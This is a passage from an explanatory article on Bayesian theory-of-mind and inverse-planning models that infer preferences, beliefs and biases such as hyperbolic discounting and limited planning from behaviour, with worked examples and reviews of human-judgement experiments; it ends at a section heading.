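# Inferring hidden behavioural traits with Bayesian theory-of-mind models: the role of priors and the problem of human heuristics

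## How Bayes' rule turns behaviour into hidden traits

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to use them to explain and predict behaviour. A Bayesian theory-of-mind model represents this ability mathematically. It describes how desires and beliefs lead to actions, and it uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, to infer the desires and beliefs from the actions. Psychologists use such models as theories of how people understand one another, and engineers use them to build machines that infer what a user is trying to do. The *actor* is the person or agent being watched, and the *observer* is the person or model drawing the inferences. The observer may infer a passing state, such as a mistaken belief about opening hours, or a *behavioural trait*, which is a lasting hidden property that shapes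 choices, such as a preference, a bias or a limit on planning.

Suppose a friend goes out for coffee, walks past a café close to home and continues to one further away. Three hypotheses could explain this same walk. The friend may prefer the far café (H1). The friend may prefer the near one but wrongly think it is closed today (H2). Or the friend may prefer the near one and know it is open, but have walked past it by mistake while deep in thought (H3).

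### From the intentional stance to inverse planning

The idea behind Bayesian theory-of-mind models is older than the models themselves. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how someone might predict the moves of a chess computer. In principle, they could do so from its physics or its program, but the best machines of the day were too complex for either method. The remaining option was to work out which move would be most rational, given the machine's goals and information. Dennett called this the intentional stance. A decade later, *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) set it out as a procedure in which one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

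That procedure goes from mind to action. Explaining the friend's detour means reasoning from action to mind, and Dennett had already identified the main difficulty in the 1971 paper. He wrote that ascriptions of belief and desire "must be interdependent". The walk is evidence that the friend prefers the far café only if the friend knows that the near one is open. Dennett also noticed that when a prediction fails, people first suppose that the person had not seen or heard something, or had other priorities, and only later question the person's rationality. In the café case, they would try H1 and H2 before H3. Dennett gave no rule for how much weight each of these explanations deserves, but probability theory provides one.

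In 2005, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe proposed the name "inverse planning" in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. They borrowed it from vision science, where researchers describe sight as inverse graphics because the brain recovers a scene from an image. Similarly, an observer recovers the goal behind a sequence of actions by inverting a model of planning. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) discusses this work alongside a model by Verma and Rao, also from 2005, and notes that both are related to inverse reinforcement learning. This family of artificial intelligence methods uses an actor's behaviour to recover a *reward function*, a numerical description of what the actor wants. Inverse planning differs mainly in the goals it considers. People attribute structured aims to each other, such as reaching a piece of cheese by way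 of a particular corner, and Baker and colleagues built such aims into their models.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule needs two numbers for every hypothesis. The *prior* is the probability that the observer gives to the hypothesis before seeing the behaviour. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed behaviour if the hypothesis is true. Their product, rescaled so that the results for all hypotheses add up to one, is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis once the observer has taken the behaviour into account:

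P(hypothesis | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to" and stands for the rescaling.

Suppose the walk to the far café has likelihood 0.9 under H1 and H2, and 0.1 under H3. Observer A knows the friend is fussy about coffee and starts with priors of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.54, 0.09 and 0.03, and dividing these products by their sum, 0.66, gives the posteriors. Observer B remembers that the near café was shut for repairs last month and that the friend saw it closed, so B starts with priors of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

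| Hypothesis | Likelihood of the walk | A: prior | A: posterior | B: prior | B: posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: prefers the far café | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.2 | 0.24 |
| H2: prefers the near one, thinks it is closed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| H3: prefers the near one, slipped | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.03 |

Both observers saw the same walk, used the same likelihoods and calculated correctly. A is now fairly sure that the friend likes the far café, while B thinks it about three times as probable that the friend is mistaken about the near one.

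### Where the likelihoods come from

A likelihood of 0.9 should follow from some account of how people choose. The usual account is *softmax choice*, a rule by which an actor takes better options more often but not always. For an action *a*,

P(a) ∝ exp(β · value(a))

where exp is the exponential function and β sets how reliably the actor picks the best option. At β = 0 the actor chooses at random, and as β grows the best option wins nearly every time.

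The same rule gives the likelihood of the friend's choice under all three hypotheses. If the far café is worth one unit more to the friend under H1, after allowing for the longer walk, and β is 2.2, the friend is about nine times as likely to choose the far café as the near one (exp(2.2) ≈ 9). The probabilities are therefore about 0.9 and 0.1. Under H2 the far café has the same advantage, because the friend believes the near one is shut and expects no coffee there, so the probability of choosing the far café is again 0.9. Under H3 the near café is worth one unit more, so the probability that the friend walks to the far one by mistake is 0.1.

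The strength of the inference depends on β. At 2.2, one walk favours H1 over H3 by nine to one; at 4.4 it would favour H1 by about 81 to one, and at 1 by less than three to one. An observer who overestimates the friend's reliability will therefore read too much into a single outing. Choices reveal only the product of β and the difference in value, so a mild preference that the friend acts on carefully can give the same probabilities as a strong preference that the friend acts on carelessly.

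Most behaviour consists of many steps, and the value of a step depends on what it makes possible later. The standard way to model this is a *Markov decision process*, which lists the situations an actor can be in, the actions open in each, the chance that an action leads to each next situation, and the rewards or penalties. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) illustrates it with golf. The situation includes the ball's position and the score so far, an action is a choice of club and shot, the result of a shot is uncertain, and every stroke has a penalty of one. For the friend, the situations are street corners, each block walked has a small penalty, and coffee ends the trip with a reward. The value of a step is the expected value of the place it leads to, minus its penalty. The observer computes these values for each candidate goal, uses softmax to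 turn them into probabilities at each corner, and multiplies the probabilities of the steps taken to get the likelihood of the whole walk.

In its plain form, this process assumes that the actor knows the true state of the world, so it cannot represent H2. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, replaced it with a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the actor assigns probabilities to possible worlds (near café open, near café shut), updates them based on what it sees, and plans accordingly. The observer then infers beliefs and desires jointly. The method has changed little since. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) still applies a softmax rule to the estimated cost of the best plan and computes a joint posterior over goals and beliefs.

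### Three ways in which priors matter

The gap between A and B looks like a single disagreement about priors, but its parts behave quite differently as evidence comes in.

A and B disagree about slips, giving H3 prior probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose the friend makes the same walk three times, with the same beliefs and tastes each time, so that any slips are independent accidents. Each walk cuts the probability of H3 by a factor of nine relative to H1 and H2, so three walks cut it by a factor of 729. Both observers now put H3 below 0.001, and this part of the prior has washed out. The same thing happens in the 2005 model. Baker and colleagues gave simple goals a higher prior probability than complicated ones, yet a mouse that keeps running through the same unmarked spot on its way to the cheese soon makes the complicated goal more probable. General theorems describe conditions under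 which observers who share ever more evidence should expect to end up in agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* reports a standing worry that this may take too long. Three walks are enough here because the likelihoods are far apart. If they had been 0.6 and 0.4, the observers would have needed seventeen walks to reduce the probability of H3 as much.

Their disagreement about H1 and H2 never shrinks. A began by thinking H1 six times as probable as H2, and B by thinking it a third as probable. Both hypotheses give every walk a likelihood of 0.9, so each walk multiplies both by the same number and the ratio stays where the prior set it. After a thousand walks A will be at 0.86 for H1 and 0.14 for H2, and B at 0.25 and 0.75. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* when enough data of the given kind would determine it uniquely, and this ratio is not.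 Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, writes that there is "no Bayesian free lunch". One can always compute a posterior, but for some quantities it will equal the prior. A post on Columbia University's statistics blog, *How to think about "identifiability" in Bayesian inference?* (2014), describes such a quantity as "identified from the prior but not the likelihood". Nothing in the output looks wrong, because the probabilities still settle down as data accumulate. A *designer*, the person who builds a model and wants to read meaningful traits from its output, can therefore easily mistake a steady 0.86 for something the data have shown.

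Giving H1 and H2 equal priors is still a choice, and the result depends on how the observer divides up the possibilities. If B splits H2 into "thinks it is closed" and "thinks it is full", equal priors lower H1 from a half to a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the classic form of this puzzle, in which spreading probability evenly over a square's possible side lengths contradicts spreading it evenly over its possible areas. The setting does not supply a list of the things a friend might believe about a café. Equal priors are easier to defend when it does, as in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), where the observer has to work out which of several wizards in a game holds an amulet and the model starts with the same probability for every blue wizard.

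The remaining danger is that the observer may give the true explanation no probability at all. The explanations a model includes form its *hypothesis space*, and anything outside it has probability zero. If B's model omits H2, perhaps because its designer assumed that people know which cafés are open, H1 and H3 start at 0.5 each. One walk raises the probability of H1 to 0.9, two raise it to 0.988 and three to 0.9986. If the friend in fact prefers the near café but believes it is shut, the model now gives almost all its probability to a false explanation, and further walks will increase that probability. Bayes' rule cannot correct the error, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is zero and the rule has no step that adds a missing explanation. The error also doesn't show up as poor fit, since H1 predicts the walks as well as the true hypothesis does.

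Leaving a possibility out of the model can also make a sensible actor look erratic. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who walks down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. The simplest of their 2009 models allows one fixed goal per actor, so it can explain the turn only as noise (a low β). A model that allows goals to change can infer that she changed her mind, and one that allows subgoals can infer that she had first dropped off a letter.

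### Evidence that separates a preference from a belief

An observer can change the ratio of H1 to H2 only by seeing an event that is more probable under one hypothesis than the other. More walks of the same kind will not help, but a small change in the situation will. Suppose someone tells the friend that the near café is open, and the friend believes it. The likelihood of walking to the far café stays at 0.9 under H1 but drops to 0.1 under H2, because under H2 the friend prefers the near café and now believes it is open.

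The posteriors in the table serve as priors for the next observation. If the friend still goes to the far café, the probability of H1 rises to 0.98 for A and from 0.24 to 0.74 for B. If the friend goes to the near one, H2 becomes the most probable hypothesis for both, at 0.50 for A and 0.93 for B. A second visit to the near café would make even A about 95 per cent sure that the friend prefers it. But A could not learn from such visits whether the original walk came from a false belief or a slip, because a friend who knows that the near café is open behaves the same way under H2 and H3.

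Often the observer cannot intervene but can check what the actor could have known. Baker and colleagues describe Harold, who walks to the campus library and finds it locked. He may have believed it was open, or he may have needed a book so badly that a slim chance was worth the trip. The second explanation becomes more likely if he arrives at midnight on a Saturday. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may know that the library is closed and want only to use the night drop box. In another example, a hungry student walks past a Korean food truck to look behind a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. The student probably likes the absent Mexican truck best of the three that visit the campus. The observer can infer this only by keeping track of what the student could see at each point.

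Economists met the same problem in data on choices. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives a clear example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimenters had taken as a sign of fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences (selfish or fair) with three sets of expectations about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four are selfish. An observer who starts with equal probabilities for the six types therefore gives fairness a probability of one half both before and after seeing an even offer.

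Manski concluded that economists should ask people for their expectations, as probabilities, and combine the answers with their choices. In the café example, this means asking the friend whether the near one is open. The other approach, varying the circumstances, has some theoretical support. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward function, but Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for actors whose choices contain a certain kind of randomness, watching them pursue the same rewards in sufficiently different environments resolves the ambiguity. Their result covers only rewards, and it assumes the observer knows how the actor turns rewards into actions.

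### When the actor is not rational

That assumption is the weak point when people behave irrationally. Softmax choice allows for error, but only random error that becomes rarer as the loss in utility grows. H3 is an error of this type, so three walks were enough to rule it out. Many human failings, however, are systematic. A fourth hypothesis, H4, is that the friend prefers the near café, knows that it is open, and walks to the far one out of habit. A strong habit might also give each walk a likelihood of 0.9. Repeated walks would then rule out H3 but leave H4 exactly as probable, relative to a genuine preference for the far café, as it was at the start. An observer whose model contains only softmax error would make a worse mistake, counting every habitual walk as more evidence that the friend prefers the far café.

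The observer now has to infer the goal and the fault together. Every goal can be paired with every fault, which multiplies the hypotheses, and many of the pairs predict the same actions. For example, an actor who wants the far café and has no fault can behave just like one who wants the near café but has a strong habit. A mathematical proof shows that an observer cannot separate goals from biases using behaviour alone, without further assumptions about the actor. The founding works mostly left this problem for later. Dennett started from perfect rationality, to "revise downward" as needed, and set actual irrationality aside as a difficult problem of interpretation. Baker and colleagues listed irrational types of actor among the challenges for future work. A designer cannot solve the problem by writing down the correct model of human choice, because, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification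 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, the true relation between people's preferences and their behaviour is very complex.

A fault is easier to detect when the designer can describe it precisely enough to predict the behaviour it would cause. If habit explains the detour, a friend who sets out from an unfamiliar street, with no routine to follow, should go to the near café, whereas a friend who prefers the far one should still make the longer walk.

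## Procrastination and false beliefs: choosing where to eat

Economists and psychologists have precisely described the human tendency to make a plan and then drop it when a temptation is close. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built an inverse-planning model that allowed for both this tendency and false beliefs, and applied it to someone walking through a town to find lunch. The model uses the person's route to infer what they like to eat, what they know about the restaurants and how easily they give in to temptation. Evans and colleagues then showed the same routes to human subjects and compared their inferences with the model's.

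### A preference that reverses on the way

Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. *Hyperbolic discounting* is one rule for how much less. If a reward u arrives after a delay d, its present value is

u / (1 + kd)

where k sets the strength of the discounting. At k = 0, delay makes no difference.

Suppose k = 1 and a person can choose between a reward of 6 after four steps and one of 10 after six. At first the larger reward looks better, at 1.43 against 1.2. The table shows what happens as the person gets closer.

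| Steps until the smaller reward | Value of the 6 | Value of the 10, two steps further on |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.20 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 0 | 6.00 | 3.33 |

The preference reverses even though the rewards stay the same. The two extra steps change the divisor from 5 to 7 when both rewards are distant, but from 1 to 3 when the smaller reward is immediately available. Evans and colleagues give an example with money, in which someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30.

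The usual assumption in economics and machine learning is *exponential discounting*, which multiplies a reward by a fixed fraction for every step of delay. Two extra steps reduce its value by the same proportion at any distance. If the fraction is 0.8, the reward of 10 is always worth about 7 per cent more than the reward of 6. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, note that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces preference reversals, and that people in experiments do show such reversals, in ways that fit the hyperbolic rule.

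### Two walks to lunch

The town is a grid of streets with a Vegetarian Café, a Noodle Shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the starting point than D2. The shortest path to the café passes D2, while a longer one passes the Noodle Shop instead.

Alice sets off along the shortest path to the café, then turns left into D2 and eats there. If she wanted a donut, she should have gone to D1, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Beth takes the longer path and eats at the café.

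Hyperbolic discounting can explain both walks, but only with an assumption about how each woman expects to choose later. The model uses a distinction that O'Donoghue and Rabin drew in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). A *Naive* actor assumes she will keep weighing her options as she does now, so she does not foresee the reversal. A *Sophisticated* actor foresees it and plans around it.

Suppose, for illustration, that k = 1, a donut is worth 6 and a meal at the café is worth 12.

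| Plan | Steps to the food | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Donut at D1 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Donut at D2 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Café by the short path | 8 | 1.33 |
| Café by the long path | 10 | 1.09 |

Alice is Naive. She picks the plan with the highest value, the short path to the café. At the door of D2, a donut is worth 6 to her but the café, two steps further on, is worth 4, so she goes into D2. Beth has the same tastes and the same k, but she is Sophisticated. She knows that she would end up at D2 on the short path, so that path is worth 0.86 to her. She takes the long way round, which is worth 1.09, compared with 1.00 for D1.

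In the model's equations, these two planners differ only in the delay d they use when simulating their own future choices. Both value an action by adding its discounted reward to the expected value of what they will do next, and d goes up by one for each step ahead. When a Naive planner simulates her choice at D2's door, she leaves d at six, as if she would still be looking at the donut from the start. A Sophisticated planner resets d to zero, which is the delay she will face when she gets there.

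Foresight does not always keep Beth from buying a donut. If the long path were closed, she would go straight to D1, because she expects to give in at D2 anyway and D1 is closer. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe the same pattern in a related model of self-control, where sophistication reduces procrastination over tasks with immediate costs but makes people even quicker to take immediate rewards. Beth could walk past D2 only if she valued the café more than she does now. At a value of 20, the café would be worth 6.67 to her at D2's door, more than the donut.

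### Inferring tastes, beliefs and discounting together

Each hypothesis in the model fully describes a possible person by specifying what each restaurant is worth to them, what they believe about which ones are open, whether they are Naive, Sophisticated or free of discounting, how large k is, and how noisy their choices are (the softmax parameter β). Evans and colleagues gave each component an independent uniform prior within fixed limits, replaced continuous quantities with a grid of values, and calculated the posterior over all the combinations.

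The model represents the actor as a short computer program in which the function that chooses actions and the function that values them call each other. A designer can add another bias by editing this program, but has to know what the bias is. Later work instead trains neural networks to learn such biases from behaviour.

Evans and colleagues began with the simplest case, in which the person knows all the restaurants and the two donut branches are identical. In the model, Alice's walk then has two possible explanations, very noisy choice or Naive planning. If she is Naive, the walk limits her possible tastes. With the distances above, k = 1, and a donut worth 6, the café must be worth more than 9 to her, or she would have gone to D1. It must also be worth less than 18, or she would have walked past D2. The posterior in the paper has the same shape, a band in which the café is worth more than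 the donut but not too much more.

Beth's detour gives a similar band, from 11 to 18, if k is 1. But the observer does not know k, and a higher k can offset a higher café value. A café worth 25 to someone with k = 2 produces the same detour as one worth 12 to someone with k = 1. The observer can therefore infer from one walk that Beth prefers the café to donuts, but may not be able to tell by how much.

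The full model also divides each restaurant's reward into a part that comes on arrival and a part that comes one step later. At k = 1, an agent at the door values a reward of 10 at 10 if it comes immediately and at 5 if it comes one step later. This lets the model represent food that is more tempting than its total value would suggest.

A false belief could also explain Beth's route. Suppose the Noodle Shop on her way is closed. She may have been avoiding donuts, or she may have gone for noodles and found the shop closed. If she strongly believed it was open, her walk is most probable when she values noodles highly. If she knew it was closed, her walk is equally probable whether she loves noodles or hates them. The observer therefore has to infer what she believed to infer how much she likes noodles.

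### The same walks under an assumption of rational choice

If the two donut branches are identical and Alice knows about both, a rational-choice model, which allows only softmax error, has to attribute her walk to noise. If it assumes a high level of noise, it can infer little from anything else she does.

The two approaches disagree most clearly in an example with three lunches. The same person eats at the donut chain twice and at the Vegetarian Café once, taking Beth's detour to reach the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and has to treat the café visit as noise, which makes its predictions about future meals vague. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Someone who prefers donuts has no reason to take a long detour to eat vegetables, but a Sophisticated person who prefers the café will still eat donuts when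 they can't avoid the temptation.

That 0.59 depends on the priors, and Evans and colleagues report that it rises when they give high levels of noise a lower prior probability. Noise is the best available explanation for a donut lover's detour, so making it less plausible strengthens the case for temptation. The model also assumes that the person's type stays fixed over all three lunches, although someone might become Sophisticated after giving in a few times. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies observers of actors who are still learning to act well. It proves guarantees for some methods of inferring such an actor's preferences and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

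A rational-choice model can also predict behaviour well but infer the wrong preferences, as the café model that left out false beliefs did. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that infers that this person likes smoking will correctly predict that they will smoke tomorrow, but it will misrepresent what they value.

Procrastination works the same way, and Evans and colleagues give an example in their slides on this work. A friend asks for comments on a paper due in eight days. Writing them takes a day and lowers the actor's utility by 1. Each day between finishing the comments and the deadline adds a benefit R, because earlier comments help more, while each day the promise goes unfulfilled lowers utility slightly. The actor promises at once and then does nothing for the remaining seven days.

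A rational actor would never plan to do this. If six days of benefit outweigh the cost, they promise and do the work the next day, and otherwise they never promise. For a Naive actor with k = 1 and R = 0.5, the comments are worth writing, since the total benefit is 3 and the cost is 1. On the first day, working tomorrow appears to have a cost of 0.5 and a benefit of 0.61, so they promise. The next day, working now has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 0.80, while waiting another day appears to have a cost of 0.5 and a benefit of 0.55, so they put it off. A day later, too little time remains for any plan to look worthwhile, and they never write the comments.

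Evans and colleagues asked what an observer should conclude about R. A model that assumes rational choice infers that R is low and that the actor is very noisy, since only a random error could explain the promise. A model that allows for discounting infers a higher R, though still a low one, because strong discounting could explain part of the delay. Both models predict another day without comments. But they give different estimates of how much the actor cares about the friend, which matters to anyone deciding whether to offer help.

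*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) studies actors with two decision systems and shows that a rational-choice model can infer their goals incorrectly and recommend interventions that leave them worse off. For example, a lunch service that had learned from Alice's visits to D2 might start ordering donuts for her in advance, even though she would order from the café if she chose a day ahead, with both meals equally far off.

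### How people explained the walks

The three experiments test whether people's interpretations of the routes match the model's. In the first, 120 subjects saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the person had accurate information about the restaurants, and they had seen two earlier lunches that suggested she liked the Vegetarian Café. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. Evans and colleagues took these from the most common answers in a pilot study where people wrote their own explanations. For Alice's walk, the options were that the donuts had tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred donuts, or that the café was too far. For Beth's, they were that she was avoiding temptation, that she wanted variety, that she liked the walk, or that she wanted to try the Noodle Shop.

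Temptation got the highest average rating as an explanation for Alice, and avoiding temptation got the highest for Beth. People clearly find these explanations natural. But the set-up had ruled out or weakened many rival explanations, since subjects knew there were no false beliefs and had reason to think that the person liked the café.

In the second experiment, subjects saw a single walk, without the earlier lunches or the assurance that the person knew the restaurants. The Noodle Shop was closed in Beth's version, and in Alice's version one donut branch might be better than the other. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words, and 40 did the same for Beth's. Evans and colleagues sorted the explanations into temptation, false belief, preference and other. One subject wrote of Alice's route that the person "did not know there was a closer location".

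This time people offered false beliefs and preferences as explanations more often than time inconsistency, and the model ranked them the same way. Evans and colleagues attribute this to the assumptions each explanation requires. Even if the observer knows that Alice is Naive, her walk is fairly improbable, because it requires the values of the donut and the café to fall in a narrow range.

The distances used earlier allow a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose the donut and the café are each equally likely to have any value from 0 to 10, and ignore noise and the effort of walking. A Naive person with k = 1 takes Alice's route only if the café is worth between 1.5 and 3 times as much as the donut, which is true of one pair of values in six. A person who does not discount and has never heard of D1 takes the same route whenever they prefer donuts to the café, which is true of half the pairs.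 The walk is therefore three times as probable under the false belief. Bayes' rule similarly penalises any explanation that works only for finely balanced values, even if the designer never gave it a low prior.

The match with people is looser than it may sound. Evans and colleagues report that people and the model agree on the three highest-scoring categories, but there were only four categories, and the remaining one was "other". The model's scores also reflect only how probable the walk is under each explanation, not how common each explanation is in daily life, which people may well consider when they write explanations.

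In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw the three lunches and judged whether the person preferred the café or the donut chain. Fifty-four per cent chose the café, which Evans and colleagues compare with the model's 0.59. They give a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. If each subject gave one answer, the standard formula would make the margin about twice as wide. The two figures also measure different things, since one is a share of people and the other a degree of confidence. The result is still evidence against the idea that subjects simply infer a preference for whatever the person ate most often, because nearly all of them would then have chosen the donut chain.

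None of the experiments could show that an inference was correct. Alice and Beth are fictional characters on a map, so the inferences could only be compared with other people's judgements of them. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and say that finding alternatives to human judgement is a priority for further work.

### What stays open when the discounting rule is known

So far, the observer has had to infer the actor's discounting along with everything else. Skalse and Abate prove that an observer can be unable to determine what would be best for the actor even when they know the exact discounting rule, whether the actor is Naive or Sophisticated, and how noisy the choices are, no matter how long they watch the actor in one environment.

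Skalse and Abate give the example of a person who can go home or buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1. Once at the gym, the person can leave or exercise. Exercising has a reward of −16 and leads one step later to benefits worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than leaving. A Naive person buys the membership and goes home without exercising. A Sophisticated person foresees this and never joins. Skalse and Abate add a *resolute* type, who sticks to the first plan and exercises.

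A method from their proof produces a second set of rewards that leads to exactly the same behaviour. It adds 14 to the reward for joining and subtracts 28 from both options at the gym. Those options come one step later, so at the start they are discounted by half and the two changes cancel. At the gym, both options are worse by the same amount, which does not affect a softmax choice.

| | Original rewards | Altered rewards |
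|---|---|---|
| Buy the membership | −1 | 13 |
| Exercise | −16 | −44 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Leave the gym without exercising | 0 | −28 |
| Go home at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Joining and exercising, discounted from the start | 1 | 1 |
| Joining and exercising, without discounting | 13 | −1 |

Only the last row matters to someone who wants to help. With the original rewards, the person would be better off exercising and needs help sticking to the plan. With the altered rewards, they enjoy joining but hate the gym so much that they would do better to stay at home. Watching them in this setting will never show which explanation is true. In a Bayesian model, the ratio of the two explanations' probabilities would stay at its prior value.

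Skalse and Abate show that the problem in the gym example arises in almost any environment that has a limited length and in which actions affect where the actor ends up. For every set of rewards, there is another that produces the same behaviour but has a different best course of action under exponential discounting. The only exception in their theorem is an exponential rule that discounts the first step by the same fraction as the actor does. Some ambiguity exists for exponential discounters too, but it does no harm as long as the designer keeps to the actor's own discount rate. The ambiguity becomes harmful when the designer wants to work out what the person would choose without the bias, which is usually the reason for modelling it.

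Outside knowledge can help an observer infer rewards from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a condition from van der Laan and colleagues under which behaviour identifies rewards exactly. The observer must know of some way of acting that has an expected reward of zero in every situation. In the gym example, just knowing that leaving carries no penalty would rule out the altered rewards, which give it a penalty of 28.

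Changing the timing can also help, consistent with Cao and colleagues' finding that different environments reveal more about rewards. Suppose the first visit to the gym comes one step later. A Sophisticated person still expects to leave without exercising. With the original rewards, joining is worth −1, so they still stay at home. With the altered rewards, joining is worth 13 − 28/3, or about 3.7, so they buy the membership.

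## Limited planning and limited attention: puzzles and simulated driving

The walkers in Evans and colleagues' model could work out where every route led, but they failed because of how they valued delay. People also fail because they don't think far enough ahead or because they overlook something that matters. For example, someone who forgets their keys and locks themselves out didn't do so because they wanted to be outside.

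Softmax choice handles such mistakes badly because it gives a low probability to errors with serious consequences. Being locked out is serious, so an observer who assumes softmax will read the shut door as strong evidence that the person did not want to get back in.

### A planner that stops early

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, proposed a different actor, who searches for a plan for a limited time, carries out what the search has found, and then plans again. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, added actors who confuse their goals or make mistakes in carrying out their plans. They tested the model on two puzzles. In one, an actor walks through a maze to reach one of three gems, some behind locked doors. In the other,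 an actor stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words.

The process starts with a goal from this fixed set. At each step, the goal has a small probability of changing to a similar one, so that the actor tries to spell "paer" instead of "pear". After such a change, the actor has the same probability of returning to the right word.

The actor then checks the current plan. If it covers the present step and includes the present situation, the actor keeps it without planning further. Otherwise the actor draws a random search budget, which is the number of situations to consider before acting. The budget follows a negative binomial distribution, which counts the successes before the r-th failure when each trial succeeds with probability q. In both experiments, r = 2 and q = 0.9 best matched people's judgements. With these values, the actor considers 18 situations on average, and most often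 eight or nine.

The search is a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm. For each situation s, A* adds the cost of getting there, c(s), to a rough estimate of the remaining cost, h(s), and explores the situation with the lowest total. The noisy version explores s with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(−(c(s) + h(s)) / γ)

At γ = 0.5, the actor is about seven times as likely to explore a situation that seems to need one step fewer than another. At γ = 0.02, they practically always explore the one that seems to need fewer steps. When the budget runs out, the actor adopts the path to the last situation explored, even if that path ends well short of the goal.

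Finally, the actor follows the plan, but with a small probability takes a random action instead, such as picking up the block next to the one they wanted.

The rough estimate h largely determines which mistakes the actor makes. In the gem puzzle, h is the distance through the maze as if every door were open. An actor with a small planning budget will therefore head straight for a gem behind two doors and may use a key on the first door before collecting what they need for the second. Each key works only once, so this mistake can make the gem permanently unreachable.

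An observer who runs the process backwards faces far too many combinations of goals, partial plans and slips to list them all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore use a particle filter, which keeps a few hundred guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It extends a plan only when the actor's moves have outrun it, and it gives more weight to guesses that match what the actor does. (Whether human observers take shortcuts of this kind is a separate question.)

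### Gems, keys and misspelled words

For the gem puzzle, Alanqary and colleagues recruited 20 people online and analysed the answers of 18. Each person watched 16 animations. In some, the actor was efficient, while in others it took a few false steps, had to go back for a key, or used up the keys and got stuck. The animations paused at chosen moments, and people picked the gem or gems they thought the actor was most likely trying to reach. They earned more for putting more probability on the correct gem.

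The rival models were a softmax actor and two versions of the full model, one without limited planning and one without slips. In one animation, the actor wants the red gem, which is behind two doors, and uses a key on the first door without collecting the other two keys. People recognised the goal as soon as that door opened, although they knew that the actor would never reach the gem. The full model also inferred this goal when the door opened. The softmax model lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow one, the only gem the actor could still reach without a key.

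Over all 16 animations, the full model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.87 with people's average answers, the highest of the four models. The softmax model and the version without limited planning did slightly better than the full model when the actor only took a few false steps, but much worse when the actor's plan was mistaken.

For the block puzzle, Alanqary and colleagues analysed the answers of 27 people, who each saw ten animations. When the actor stacked "paer", people and the full model both inferred that the intended word was "pear". The softmax model rated words such as "reap" as more likely, because they take fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model again had the best overall correlation, at 0.86, and it did best on misspellings. Some simpler models did slightly better on the other mistakes, and the softmax model did surprisingly well on short-sighted plans. Alanqary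 and colleagues suggest that random error could explain these plans because they took only one or two moves to undo.

The evidence for modelling the planner therefore comes mainly from mistakes that are long, irreversible or about the goal itself. Alanqary and colleagues also chose each model's parameters to maximise its correlation with the judgements it was supposed to explain. The full model still performed best in most of the other settings they checked.

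Both experiments scored the models only on their inferences about the actor's goal. At the end, Alanqary and colleagues also asked people about the actor's mistakes. People noticed a mistake in 81 per cent of the gem animations that contained one and in 70 per cent of the block animations, but they correctly identified slips in execution only 20 per cent of the time. So people can infer a goal correctly without knowing what kind of mistake the actor made, and a model's success at inferring goals is weak evidence that it explains the mistakes correctly.

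The observer also received the list of possible words in advance. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) drops this assumption in a later version of the block puzzle, where the observer proposes goals based on the blocks on the table. For example, an "i" stacked on an "n" leads it to propose "pink".

### When the actor plans differently

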